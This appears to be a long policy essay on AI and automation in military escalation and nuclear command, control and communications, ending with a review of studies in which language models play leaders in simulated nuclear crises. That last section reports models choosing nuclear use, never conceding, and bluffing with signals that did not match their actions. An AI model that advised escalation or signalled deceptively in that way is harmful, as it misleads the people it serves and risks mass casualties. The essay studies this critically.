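Whether the exchange escalates depends on how strong each reaction is, as well as how fast it comes. If each reaction is 10% stronger than the one before, the reactions reach about 17 times their original strength after 30 such increases. If each is 10% weaker, they fall to about 4% after the same number of steps. A force can reduce the danger by having its software respond less strongly than the provocation, but the result also depends on the opponent's rules, which the force does not know.

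### The flash-war argument

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre calls the extreme version of this problem a "flash war". He argues that faster decisions give an advantage in battle, so each side hands more of them to machines, even if it would rather not. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made decisions that were faster but bad. Once both sides have automated, a minor accident could set off a chain of reactions that grows into a much larger conflict before anyone can intervene. The same speed might also make it hard for leaders to end the fighting.

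The model for a flash war is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. US regulators found that an automated program had made sales in 20 minutes that would normally take several hours, and that high-frequency trading programs had reacted to them. Others disputed this account, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. According to Scharre, analysts at least agree that automated trading made the crash worse.

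A five-second pause in trading helped end the flash crash of May 2010. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange where the large sale took place, said its system automatically stopped trading in one contract. This gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and prices recovered. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that halted trading in individual stocks for five minutes after a 10% price swing, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. On one day in August 2015, circuit breakers paused trading more than 1,000 times.

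Scharre's main point is that nobody can impose such a pause on both sides in a war. Like traders, armed forces hide their algorithms from competitors and have strong reasons to act first. Human involvement does not always help. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, notes that human investors made the 2010 crash worse by selling as prices fell.

### Where the comparison fails

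Unlike shares traded electronically, ships, aircraft and missiles take time to move. If each reaction includes a five-minute missile flight as well as 20 seconds of computing, only one full reaction fits into the ten-minute review, so thirty rounds of missile attacks are impossible. It is more plausible that jamming, cyber operations and changes in alert could go through thirty rounds in that time, and they might convince leaders that an attack was coming. Travel time would also give less protection to forces stationed very close together.

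Munitions also run out. Trading programs can pass the same contracts back and forth many times, but a launcher with 16 missiles that fires two at each target is empty after eight engagements. Scharre notes that even an autonomous weapon attacking its own side would have to stop when it ran out of ammunition. Limited ammunition restricts the length of a flash war more than its consequences, since sinking one warship might start a longer conflict.

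Commanders can also set pauses for their own software without the enemy's consent. For example, they could require the software to stop after three exchanges, or before it attacks a new kind of target. A pause would be dangerous if the enemy kept firing, so commanders would accept it more readily if it stopped only new attacks and left defences running.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law would go further, with a treaty requiring circuit breakers in all military AI. Both sides would pause offensive action, but continue surveillance, when a measure of escalation based on the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons crossed a threshold. The center acknowledges that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the threshold. The two sides would also have to agree on the measurements during a battle, when their sensors could give different readings.

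A military cannot undo the mistaken sinking of a ship, whereas an exchange can cancel a trade that was clearly a mistake.

*AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 study by the American research organisation CNA, argues that common worries about autonomous weapons ignore the larger process through which armed forces decide to use them. This is a good answer to the fear that one rogue drone will start a war, but it works less well for battle management software, which is starting to automate that larger process. In a fictional scenario by Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), a flash war leads American and Chinese leaders to authorise a limited nuclear exchange, even though neither side has used fully autonomous weapons.

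A war between large forces that are far apart seems unlikely to end before any human can react. A more realistic danger is a fast, confusing opening that leaves leaders having to respond to losses they cannot explain.

### Missile defence and Golden Dome

The case for automation is strongest in missile defence, because the incoming missile determines how long defenders have to respond. A ship that detects a missile 30 kilometres away has 100 seconds before impact if the missile travels at 300 metres per second, or 30 seconds if it travels at 1,000 metres per second. Several missiles may also arrive at once from different directions. For this reason, US Navy warships have had an automatic mode for decades, though Scharre says that armed forces have not used such modes widely in combat.

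Golden Dome, which President Trump announced in January 2025, would apply the same logic to the defence of the whole United States. Trump's order called for interceptors in space that could hit a missile in its boost phase, the first three to five minutes of a long-range missile's flight, while its engines are burning. If the engines burn for 180 seconds, the sensors need 45 seconds to establish a track, and an interceptor needs 100 seconds to arrive, 35 seconds remain to identify the missile, assign an interceptor, approve the shot and fire. These figures are also illustrative, but no plausible figures would allow a ten-minute review.

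Humans would mostly have to decide in advance, by setting rules about when the system may fire and at what. A mistaken shot at a long-range missile would be less immediately lethal than one at an aircraft, since nobody is on board. But the system would have to distinguish an attack from a test or a space launch within seconds. China tested a missile over the Pacific in July 2026, and if an American interceptor had destroyed it, Beijing could reasonably have seen that as an attack.

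Even a system that worked perfectly could be destabilising. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts expect AI to improve American missile defences and so upset the nuclear balance, because fewer Chinese missiles would get through in retaliation. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states less confident in their second-strike capability are more likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. If that is right, automating one country's defences could encourage another to automate in more dangerous ways.

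### Planning conventional and nuclear strikes together

Another concern is that conventional and nuclear strike planning are becoming harder to separate. One reason is entanglement, meaning that both kinds of operation may depend on the same satellites and networks. Another reason is policy. According to Perry World House, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August 2026 that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" to manage the risk of nuclear escalation in a conventional war.

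A limited nuclear strike during a conventional war would need much more coordination with other forces than an all-out nuclear attack. Planners would have to keep friendly aircraft away from the explosion, share tankers and jamming support, and decide which targets conventional weapons could destroy instead. Coordinating this in one system would reduce the risk of dangerous mix-ups and might give a president a conventional alternative that separate staffs would have missed.

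Battle management software could also make a nuclear strike look like just another option in a ranked list. Software that scores options by speed and the probability of destroying the target would tend to favour nuclear weapons, unless its designers gave enough weight to the political and human consequences. The reported DASH scenarios involved conventional, cyber, space and electronic operations, so they are not evidence that software for ranking nuclear options exists. A simple precaution would be to keep nuclear options out of any tool that generates plans automatically, and to require a separate request from a senior person before planners consider them.

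### The four questions

How much battle-management software does on its own depends on what its commander approves. If the commander approves each shot, the software only recommends shots. If the commander approves a plan, the software may also choose the timing and reassign weapons as conditions change. If the commander approves only rules, the software may do everything else. A human could be said to have approved the attack in all three cases.

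These systems are meant to be connected, so isolating them would defeat their purpose. It is more useful to ask how many users rely on the same track, whether any of them has an independent sensor, and whether a commander can disconnect one faulty source without losing the rest. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators are comfortable with AI agents. Those permissions should include the authority to disconnect an agent.

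As with decision support, faster software can leave more time for checking. If the deadline stays the same, a commander who gets a plan in one minute instead of 19 has 18 more minutes to examine it. In missile defence, the enemy sets the deadline and there may be no time to spare. In most other operations the commander has some choice over the deadline, though waiting will be harder if a rival is also speeding up.

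Strikes can come closer to the enemy's nuclear forces as a battle goes on, because sites that also serve those forces may move up the target list once targets with no nuclear role have been hit. Commanders can prevent this by marking such sites in advance and requiring separate approval to strike each one, but only if they know which sites serve nuclear forces.

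## Nuclear command, control and communications

Battle-management software could lead to a strike near an opponent's nuclear forces. The opponent would use its own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to learn of the strike and decide how to respond. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite an estimate that American NC3 has more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

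Nuclear command, control and communications systems have to satisfy what Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the always/never rule: nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work otherwise. These requirements can conflict. A tool that speeds up a launch order helps meet the first, but it may remove a delay in which somebody could have noticed a mistake.

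### The five functions

John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, lists five functions of command and control, taken from US doctrine: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). He treats nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as the means of carrying them out. Austin Long, an MIT researcher who used to work for the Joint Staff, judges the risk of using AI in each function in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

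Force management covers the training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces. Software already tracks which weapons are ready. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, the Air Force now wants a single AI interface for the maintenance data on its Minuteman III missiles, which is spread across 60 disconnected systems. The missiles may have to last 66 or even 80 years, so it would be useful to predict which part will fail next. AI might also help prevent mistakes like the one in 2007, when a bomber crew flew six cruise missiles across the United States without knowing they were nuclear-armed. Long considers the risks of using AI in force management modest or negligible. Most failures would develop slowly enough for a mechanic to find them, although software that wrongly reported missiles as ready could mislead everyone who relied on those missiles.

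Planning means writing and revising plans for using nuclear weapons. Planners already use software to choose bomber routes, and machine learning does much of the initial sorting of the satellite images they use to find targets. The proposed next step is using AI to help create new options during a crisis. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in November 2024 that he would like to give a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

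Long places planning towards the safer end of the range, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop whose participants thought it was one of the riskier uses of AI. Both views are reasonable, because the risk depends on when the planning happens. Staff can check a plan for months in peacetime, but in a crisis they might have a few minutes to find an error, such as a route to North Korea that takes American missiles over Russia.

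Situation monitoring, which includes watching for missile launches, is the most automated of the five functions. American air-defence computers were processing radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s satellites could automatically detect the heat of a missile's engines. Today's warning systems use rule-based AI, meaning programs that follow rules written by engineers, to identify a launch and estimate the missile's path. People then check the result. Newer proposals would use machine learning to combine more kinds of data and reject false alarms. A failure could mean a false warning or a missed attack.

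Decision-making is the consultation that leads to an order, or to a decision to wait. A president's main aid is still a paper binder called the Black Book, though command centres also have software that displays options and their consequences. Long imagines replacing the binder in stages. The same pages could go on a tablet, which could then link to databases, suggest information the president might want, and finally recommend a course of action. Each stage is a small change from the one before, so it is hard to say where to stop. The system could fail even without making a wildly wrong recommendation, because a president with only minutes to choose might pick whichever option is at the top of the screen.

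Force direction means carrying out the decision. Once a human has decided, software can quickly compose a coded order, which goes out by several routes at once. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports that Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants AI to choose the fastest and most secure route, because a human operator could not tell which routes an enemy had compromised. Long thinks managing communications is relatively safe, but he considers software that reassigns targets during an attack, for example after a missile fails at launch, one of the riskier uses. A lost order might leave the country unable to retaliate. Because a false order could start a war, crews check each message against sealed codes, and no one person can carry it out alone.

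### From detection to an order

Suppose a long-range missile takes 30 minutes to reach the United States, which is about the longest warning time Hays gives for an intercontinental attack. The sequence below follows his account, but the timings are illustrative.

1. Minute 1: an infrared satellite detects heat from the missile's engines, and software alerts the officers on duty.
2. Minutes 2 to 5: the officers check the data and whether the satellite is working properly. They hold a conference call to assess the threat.
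3. Minutes 6 to 10: if the threat still looks real, a second conference brings in the president. A military aide opens the "football", a briefcase containing the war plans and communications equipment.
4. Minute 12: ground-based radars detect the warheads, which until now were below the horizon.
5. Minute 25: this is the last chance for the president to choose an option and confirm his identity with a code from a card called the "biscuit". The command centre then sends the order.
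6. Minute 30: the first warheads land. Any American missiles that have left their silos are already on their way, and nobody can call them back.

On these figures, the president has 15 minutes between joining the call and the deadline, 13 of them after the radar report. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes, but the same steps would take 15 minutes even if the president decided instantly.

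The deadline applies only if the president wants to launch before the warheads land. The United States deliberately does not say whether it would do that, wait for the first explosions, or wait until the attack was over. Its submarines at sea could still retaliate later. Some of the time pressure therefore comes from policy. The Federation of American Scientists suggests comparing AI with other ways to give leaders more time, such as changes in doctrine.

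The main protection against a false alarm is a rule called dual phenomenology, which calls for evidence from at least two independent kinds of sensor. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects the object, so the same fault is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system issues an alert only when two independent sensors detect a threat, although Hays thinks satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president.

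A second sensor is not always available. The United States has closed two south-facing radars, and Hays notes that this leaves it more exposed to missiles from that direction. In 2021, China tested a system that could approach from the south.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had loaded a training exercise onto a computer connected to the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and within minutes they concluded that the alarm was false. By then, fighter aircraft had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board.

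On 3 June 1980, screens again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. A cheap computer chip had failed in a communications device and was replacing zeros with 2s in the missile count. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected no missiles. The fault returned three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system had actually detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he did not expect a nuclear war to begin with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system and that radar had not confirmed the launches. Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, as people often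 say, but his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order a response. The warning would have reached them at a bad time, because relations with Washington were very tense and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise from the Norwegian coast. It looked like a missile from an American submarine, but it carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the radar crews had not received the message. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. After a few minutes of tracking, officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

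Developers hope that AI can learn to recognise misleading reflections, which might have prevented the 1983 alarm. But in 1979 AI might have made things worse, because a program that looked for the pattern of a Soviet attack would have found one in a realistic exercise. In both American cases the sensors were right. The fault was in the equipment that processed or relayed their data, and the remedy was to go back to the sensors. Software that merges data from many sensors would occupy the same place in the system as that equipment.

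### How much does an alarm prove?

Real attacks are even rarer than missile launchers among ordinary vehicles, so most alarms from an accurate sensor can again be false. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an attack is real once an alarm has sounded:

P(attack given alarm) = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the chance of an attack as estimated before the alarm, *d* is the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack. If, for example, *p* is 1 in 10,000, *d* is 99% and *f* is 1 in 1,000, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack is about 9%.

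Out of a million such occasions, 100 involve a real attack, and the sensor detects 99 of them. The other 999,900 produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only 99 of the roughly 1,100 alarms are real.

A second, equally accurate sensor whose errors are independent of the first's would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only one of the 1,000 false alarms. If both sensors report an attack, the probability that it is real is about 99%.

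If the second sensor repeats every error of the first, it also confirms all 1,000 false alarms, and the probability of a real attack stays at about 9%. If the sensors are partly independent and the second repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, the probability rises to only about 50% when both sound an alarm.

The starting probability matters just as much. If leaders think the chance of an attack is already 1%, perhaps because they are in a serious crisis, an alarm from one sensor that is no better than before raises it to 91%. Nobody can measure the starting probability, so two careful officers could see the same alarm and reach very different conclusions.

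### When AI merges the sources

Combining sources can make warnings more reliable if the sources fail for different reasons. A tool called Pathfinder already combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) says that these data used to be held in separate systems and that Pathfinder helps operators assess threats faster. However, having more sensors does not protect against an error in the program that combines their data. An officer who sees a satellite report, a radar report and an AI assessment based on both still has only two sources.

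Long suggests that AI could also use intelligence on how ready an opponent's forces are and where its submarines are patrolling. This intelligence is relevant, but during a crisis, dispersed missiles, extra patrols and heavier radio traffic may all have one cause, such as fear of being attacked. Software that counted each as separate evidence of an attack would greatly overestimate the chance of one.

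Sources can also lose their independence before they reach the warning system. Shanahan worries that language models used elsewhere in government could influence assessments that feed into nuclear planning, sometimes without attribution. If two intelligence agencies used the same model to summarise the same foreign messages, a mistranslation could appear in both reports, and each would seem to confirm the other. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

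AI can also learn only so much from past data. Missile tests and space launches provide many examples of what a rocket looks like from above, but there has never been a large nuclear attack. Developers can estimate the false-alarm rate from experience, but they have to rely on simulations to estimate how often the software would recognise such an attack.

### Benefits and risks

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could improve warning. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect when a sensor is behaving abnormally. The table lists these and other proposed benefits, with the main risk of each.

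| Proposed benefit | How AI might provide it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, more accurate warning | Rejects false tracks and identifies faulty sensors | Rejects a real attack that looks unfamiliar, or accepts false data from an opponent |
| More time to decide | Analyses data and prepares options faster | Leaders feel they should decide faster too |
| More resilient communications | Finds a new route when a link fails | A fault in the routing software affects many links at once |
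| Better maintenance | Predicts which parts will fail | Staff lose skills, or the tool spreads to more sensitive tasks |

Long thinks the risk of a false alarm from AI is probably modest compared with that of the existing semi-automated system. This is the right comparison, since the existing system has failed several times. But his estimate is a judgement. Officers also learned from those failures what to look for, and they would have to learn to recognise the different kinds of error in new software.

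The argument that AI would give leaders more time to decide is weakest for some of the most dangerous attacks. If AI cut the first ten minutes of the process in the earlier illustration to five, the president would have 20 minutes instead of 15 to respond to the long-range missile. For the submarine missile, which arrives in 12 minutes, he would have two minutes instead of none. Having two minutes could be worse than having none if it led him to act on a warning he would otherwise have waited out.

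Slowness can also be useful. At the 2026 meeting that Long's essay was written for, one speaker argued that delay can calm a nuclear crisis by leaving time for diplomacy. Some parts of NC3 are slow on purpose. Hays cites the electronic locks on most American nuclear weapons, which require a code before anyone can arm the weapon and leave time for a final human check. An engineer asked only to make the process faster might see these locks as a problem to fix.

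The case for AI is strongest in tasks where people can check the result before relying on it, such as maintenance and finding weaknesses in software. The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with these tasks and requiring a new review before any tool moves to a more sensitive one.

### American plans

In 2018 the US government's review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly. In March 2025, Strategic Command told Congress it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". It also promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Mishra and Reiner see a crucial shift between the two documents.

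Officers gave more detail at an Air & Space Forces Association conference the same month. According to Trevithick, Neuman warned that the United States would lose if it ignored AI. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict maintenance needs and identify trends in cybersecurity, with thorough testing and oversight. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

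These assurances cover the final decision better than the steps leading to it. Neuman said a human must stay in the loop because corrupted data could spoil an AI system's output, but he described that person's job as making sure the transmitted data was right. A person could confirm that the data was right and still send a president a misleading assessment.

Rules for using AI in NC3 have developed more slowly than plans to use it. Congress stated as policy in the defence act for 2025 that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". But the Federation of American Scientists reported in June 2025 that there was no known US guidance for judging proposals to add AI to NC3, or for comparing them with alternatives. In January 2026 Hays wrote that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points.

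AI in nuclear operations does not seem to be a high priority for the Pentagon in 2026. Scharre and Depp wrote in June, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), that it was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some projects continued, such as AI for NC3 cybersecurity. In September the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other data to identify missile threats. Whether or not the Pentagon classes this as a nuclear project, it could affect what a president hears in the first minutes of an attack.

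Experts disagree about how much AI is already in NC3, partly because they use the term differently. The Federation of American Scientists says that AI is already part of early warning, but by AI it mainly means older, rule-based programs. Three months later Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3, which makes sense only if those programs do not count as AI. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI into NC3 has begun. Their evidence includes agreements that let American nuclear weapons laboratories test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These agreements are fairly weak evidence about NC3, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning system or send launch orders.

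### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went further towards automation than the United States is known to have done. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. A government can prepare for this by letting lower-level commanders launch or by naming clear successors, and the United States has done both at various times. Long argues that the Soviet Union did neither because it had no clear line of succession and its civilian leaders and military did not trust each other. Instead, it built a semi-automated system called Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", which entered service in 1985.

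According to former Soviet officers, Perimeter worked roughly as follows. Senior leaders would switch it on during a crisis. The system then used sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shocks and radiation, and checked whether it could still communicate with the military high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, authority to launch passed to a small group of officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

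Humans therefore controlled two steps, switching the system on and deciding to fire the rockets. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but, by most accounts, rejected it. However, the officers in the bunker would have had little to guide them, because they would have been cut off from their commanders and the system would have indicated that a nuclear war had already begun.

Perimeter may have made leaders less likely to launch on a false warning. It responded to explosions, and clouds or a research rocket are much more easily mistaken for a distant launch than for an explosion. A leader who trusted it to retaliate also had less reason to act quickly on a doubtful warning. However, if leaders had already switched it on, and only then, events other than an attack could have met its conditions, such as a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure.

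In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service. Little is known about how it has changed since the Cold War, and nothing public shows that it uses modern AI. Some American analysts have called for a similar system.

Britain has a much simpler answer to the same problem. Each new prime minister writes letters to the captains of the country's missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack destroys the government. Long can imagine that a future leader who trusts neither his generals nor his successors might prefer an AI imitation of himself. It is unclear whether an AI could faithfully copy a leader's judgement, and nobody could test it on a real decision about whether to launch.

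### China, India and Pakistan

China's NC3 is simpler than the American or Russian version and has less Cold War equipment to replace, so Saltini and colleagues think it can adopt new technology faster. China is also building early-warning satellites and radars, and the Pentagon believes China wants to be able to launch on warning. If so, China will have to train crews and develop procedures like those the United States and Russia improved after their false alarms, possibly while adding AI.

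India and Pakistan have smaller, more centralised systems, with command centres close to their political capitals. An attack or fault at one centre could therefore disable much of that country's system. Missiles could also travel between the two countries within minutes, which makes faster warning attractive but leaves very little time to check whether a warning is real.

Secrecy creates its own risk. The Federation of American Scientists warns that governments may assume the worst about one another, for example that an opponent has connected its early-warning system to an automatic launch system. Even if mistaken, this belief would give a government a reason to strike first in a crisis or to automate its own forces.

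### The four questions

Without human approval, American NC3 can detect a launch, estimate the missile's path, raise an alert and report which forces are ready, but as far as outsiders know, it cannot order a launch. Much of what a president would know about an attack would still come from automatic steps, which he would have no practical way to repeat.

Most American NC3 systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Hays adds that newer networks of small satellites may contribute warning data without having passed the strict certification that older nuclear systems go through. Officers would need to know where each piece of data came from, and AI that merged everything into a single picture could make the sources harder to identify.

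The time available for checking depends on the task. A technician can spend days checking a prediction that a part will fail, and a planning team can spend months checking a target list. When a warning arrives, officers may have only a few minutes to contact the sensor sites, as they did in 1979. AI could give them more time to make that check, but it could also lead them to believe the check is no longer necessary.

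All NC3 systems are closely tied to nuclear forces, but their functions differ in how much they can affect a launch decision. A program that filters radar data thousands of kilometres from any missile could change what the president believes within minutes, while a maintenance program may work on the missile itself and be unable to affect the decision.

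## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

If language models help write the assessments and options that reach a president, what they tend to recommend matters. Researchers study this through simulations because no real nuclear crisis offers evidence on it.

A researcher writes a prompt that gives the model a role, such as the leader of a fictional state, describes a crisis and lists the permitted actions. The model writes out its reasoning and picks from the list. Some tests end there. In longer games, a program works out the effects of the choice, adds them to the prompt and runs the model again. The researcher then scores the choices for escalation, often on a scale that resembles Kahn's ladder. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different choices and researchers have to repeat each test.

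### Two studies from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight nations over 14 days. In each run, copies of one model controlled all eight. Each nation could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The prompt stated that the models' actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began without any conflict, and ran each combination ten times.

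The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. About 0.2% of its actions in that scenario were nuclear, and the rate for Llama-2-Chat was similar. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not use nuclear weapons in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, had the worst results. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and it once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." All the models tended to build up their armed forces.

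A higher average score does not necessarily mean more violence. In the same scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without taking any violent action, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 but occasionally launched nuclear attacks. GPT-4 scored higher because it took many more minor escalatory steps. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise a US president during a simulated crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated the discussions of similar teams. The experts and the models chose from the same 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was ten, and for GPT-4o it was nine.

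The models differed from the experts in other ways. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. When the researchers included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. But the models were sometimes less aggressive than the experts, and longer simulated discussions brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams by making them more aggressive.

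### Payne's tournament

In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time and then learned what the other had done. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models were given only descriptions of the actions.

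The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the model whose action was replaced had information showing that the change was an accident.

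The table shows how many times each model reached each level. Each model has 14 results, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war | All-out war by choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 (100%) | 12 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (100%) | 11 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) | 1 |
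| GPT-5.2 | 13 (93%) | 9 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%) | 0 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed more than any other model's between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, the median of its highest scores was 175, the value for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900, which falls between the values for a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six results without a deadline and in all eight with one. The change helped it win, as it lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one.

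Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. It had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, and the program raised both to all-out war. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game in which, according to the briefing, the opponent was about to strike first.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took, in 6.9% of choices, was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which gave the opponent nothing. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence but never offered a compromise.

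Nuclear use rarely made an opponent back down. Payne counted 28 turns in which a model reached the level of tactical nuclear use and the game continued, and the opponent de-escalated after only four. Signals were also unreliable. Claude usually did what it had signalled when the stakes were low, but 70% of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than its signals.

### Did the game invite escalation?

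The game's rules favored escalation to some extent. A model that took a milder action than its opponent tended to lose territory, and making concessions usually led to defeat. The rules did not count deaths, and mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn.

Some of the briefings also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. The briefing for the first-strike scenario included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action", and another, about regime survival, included "all options must be considered". When Gemini chose all-out war, it wrote that "the window for preemptive action is closing", repeating a sentence from its briefing almost word for word.

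This makes the effect of deadlines harder to measure, because both of these scenarios had deadlines and the scenarios without them were less extreme. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two influences. The fairest comparison is probably a race for mineral deposits, which had a deadline but no mention of nuclear weapons in its briefing. GPT-5.2's highest scores there were between 450 and 725. These are well below its median of 900 for all deadline games, but at or above every score it reached without a deadline. Deadlines therefore probably make GPT-5.2 more aggressive, though by less than the jump from 175 to 900 suggests.

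The briefings did not fully determine how the models behaved. Claude began one first-strike game by returning its forces to their starting positions, because it considered the intelligence too uncertain to act on. GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

A short list of actions might also force a model into a choice it would not otherwise make. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, checked this in a different test by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all the topics in the sample, most of the alternatives the models proposed combined listed options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Payne's list was much longer and included many ways to back down, which the models ignored, so a lack of peaceful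 options cannot explain their choices.

### What the 95% figure means

*Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's announcement of the study, reported tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that all three models used tactical nuclear weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations. That is wrong about GPT-5.2, which reached the level of tactical use in only nine of its 14 results.

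The 95% is the share of games in which at least one side took an action scoring 450 or more. An average game had about 16 turns and about 31 actions. If each action had an independent 9% chance of scoring that high, about 95% of games would include one. The models' choices were not independent, but the example shows how a fairly uncommon choice can appear in nearly every game. In a real crisis, one nuclear strike would be a catastrophe no matter how many restrained decisions came before it.

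The threshold is also imprecise, because two of the actions above 450, the strategic nuclear threat at 850 and the final warning at 950, are threats. A model that jumped straight to either would count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne writes that on three occasions states made strategic threats without the nuclear threshold having been crossed, so the true share of games with nuclear use may be somewhat lower than 95%.

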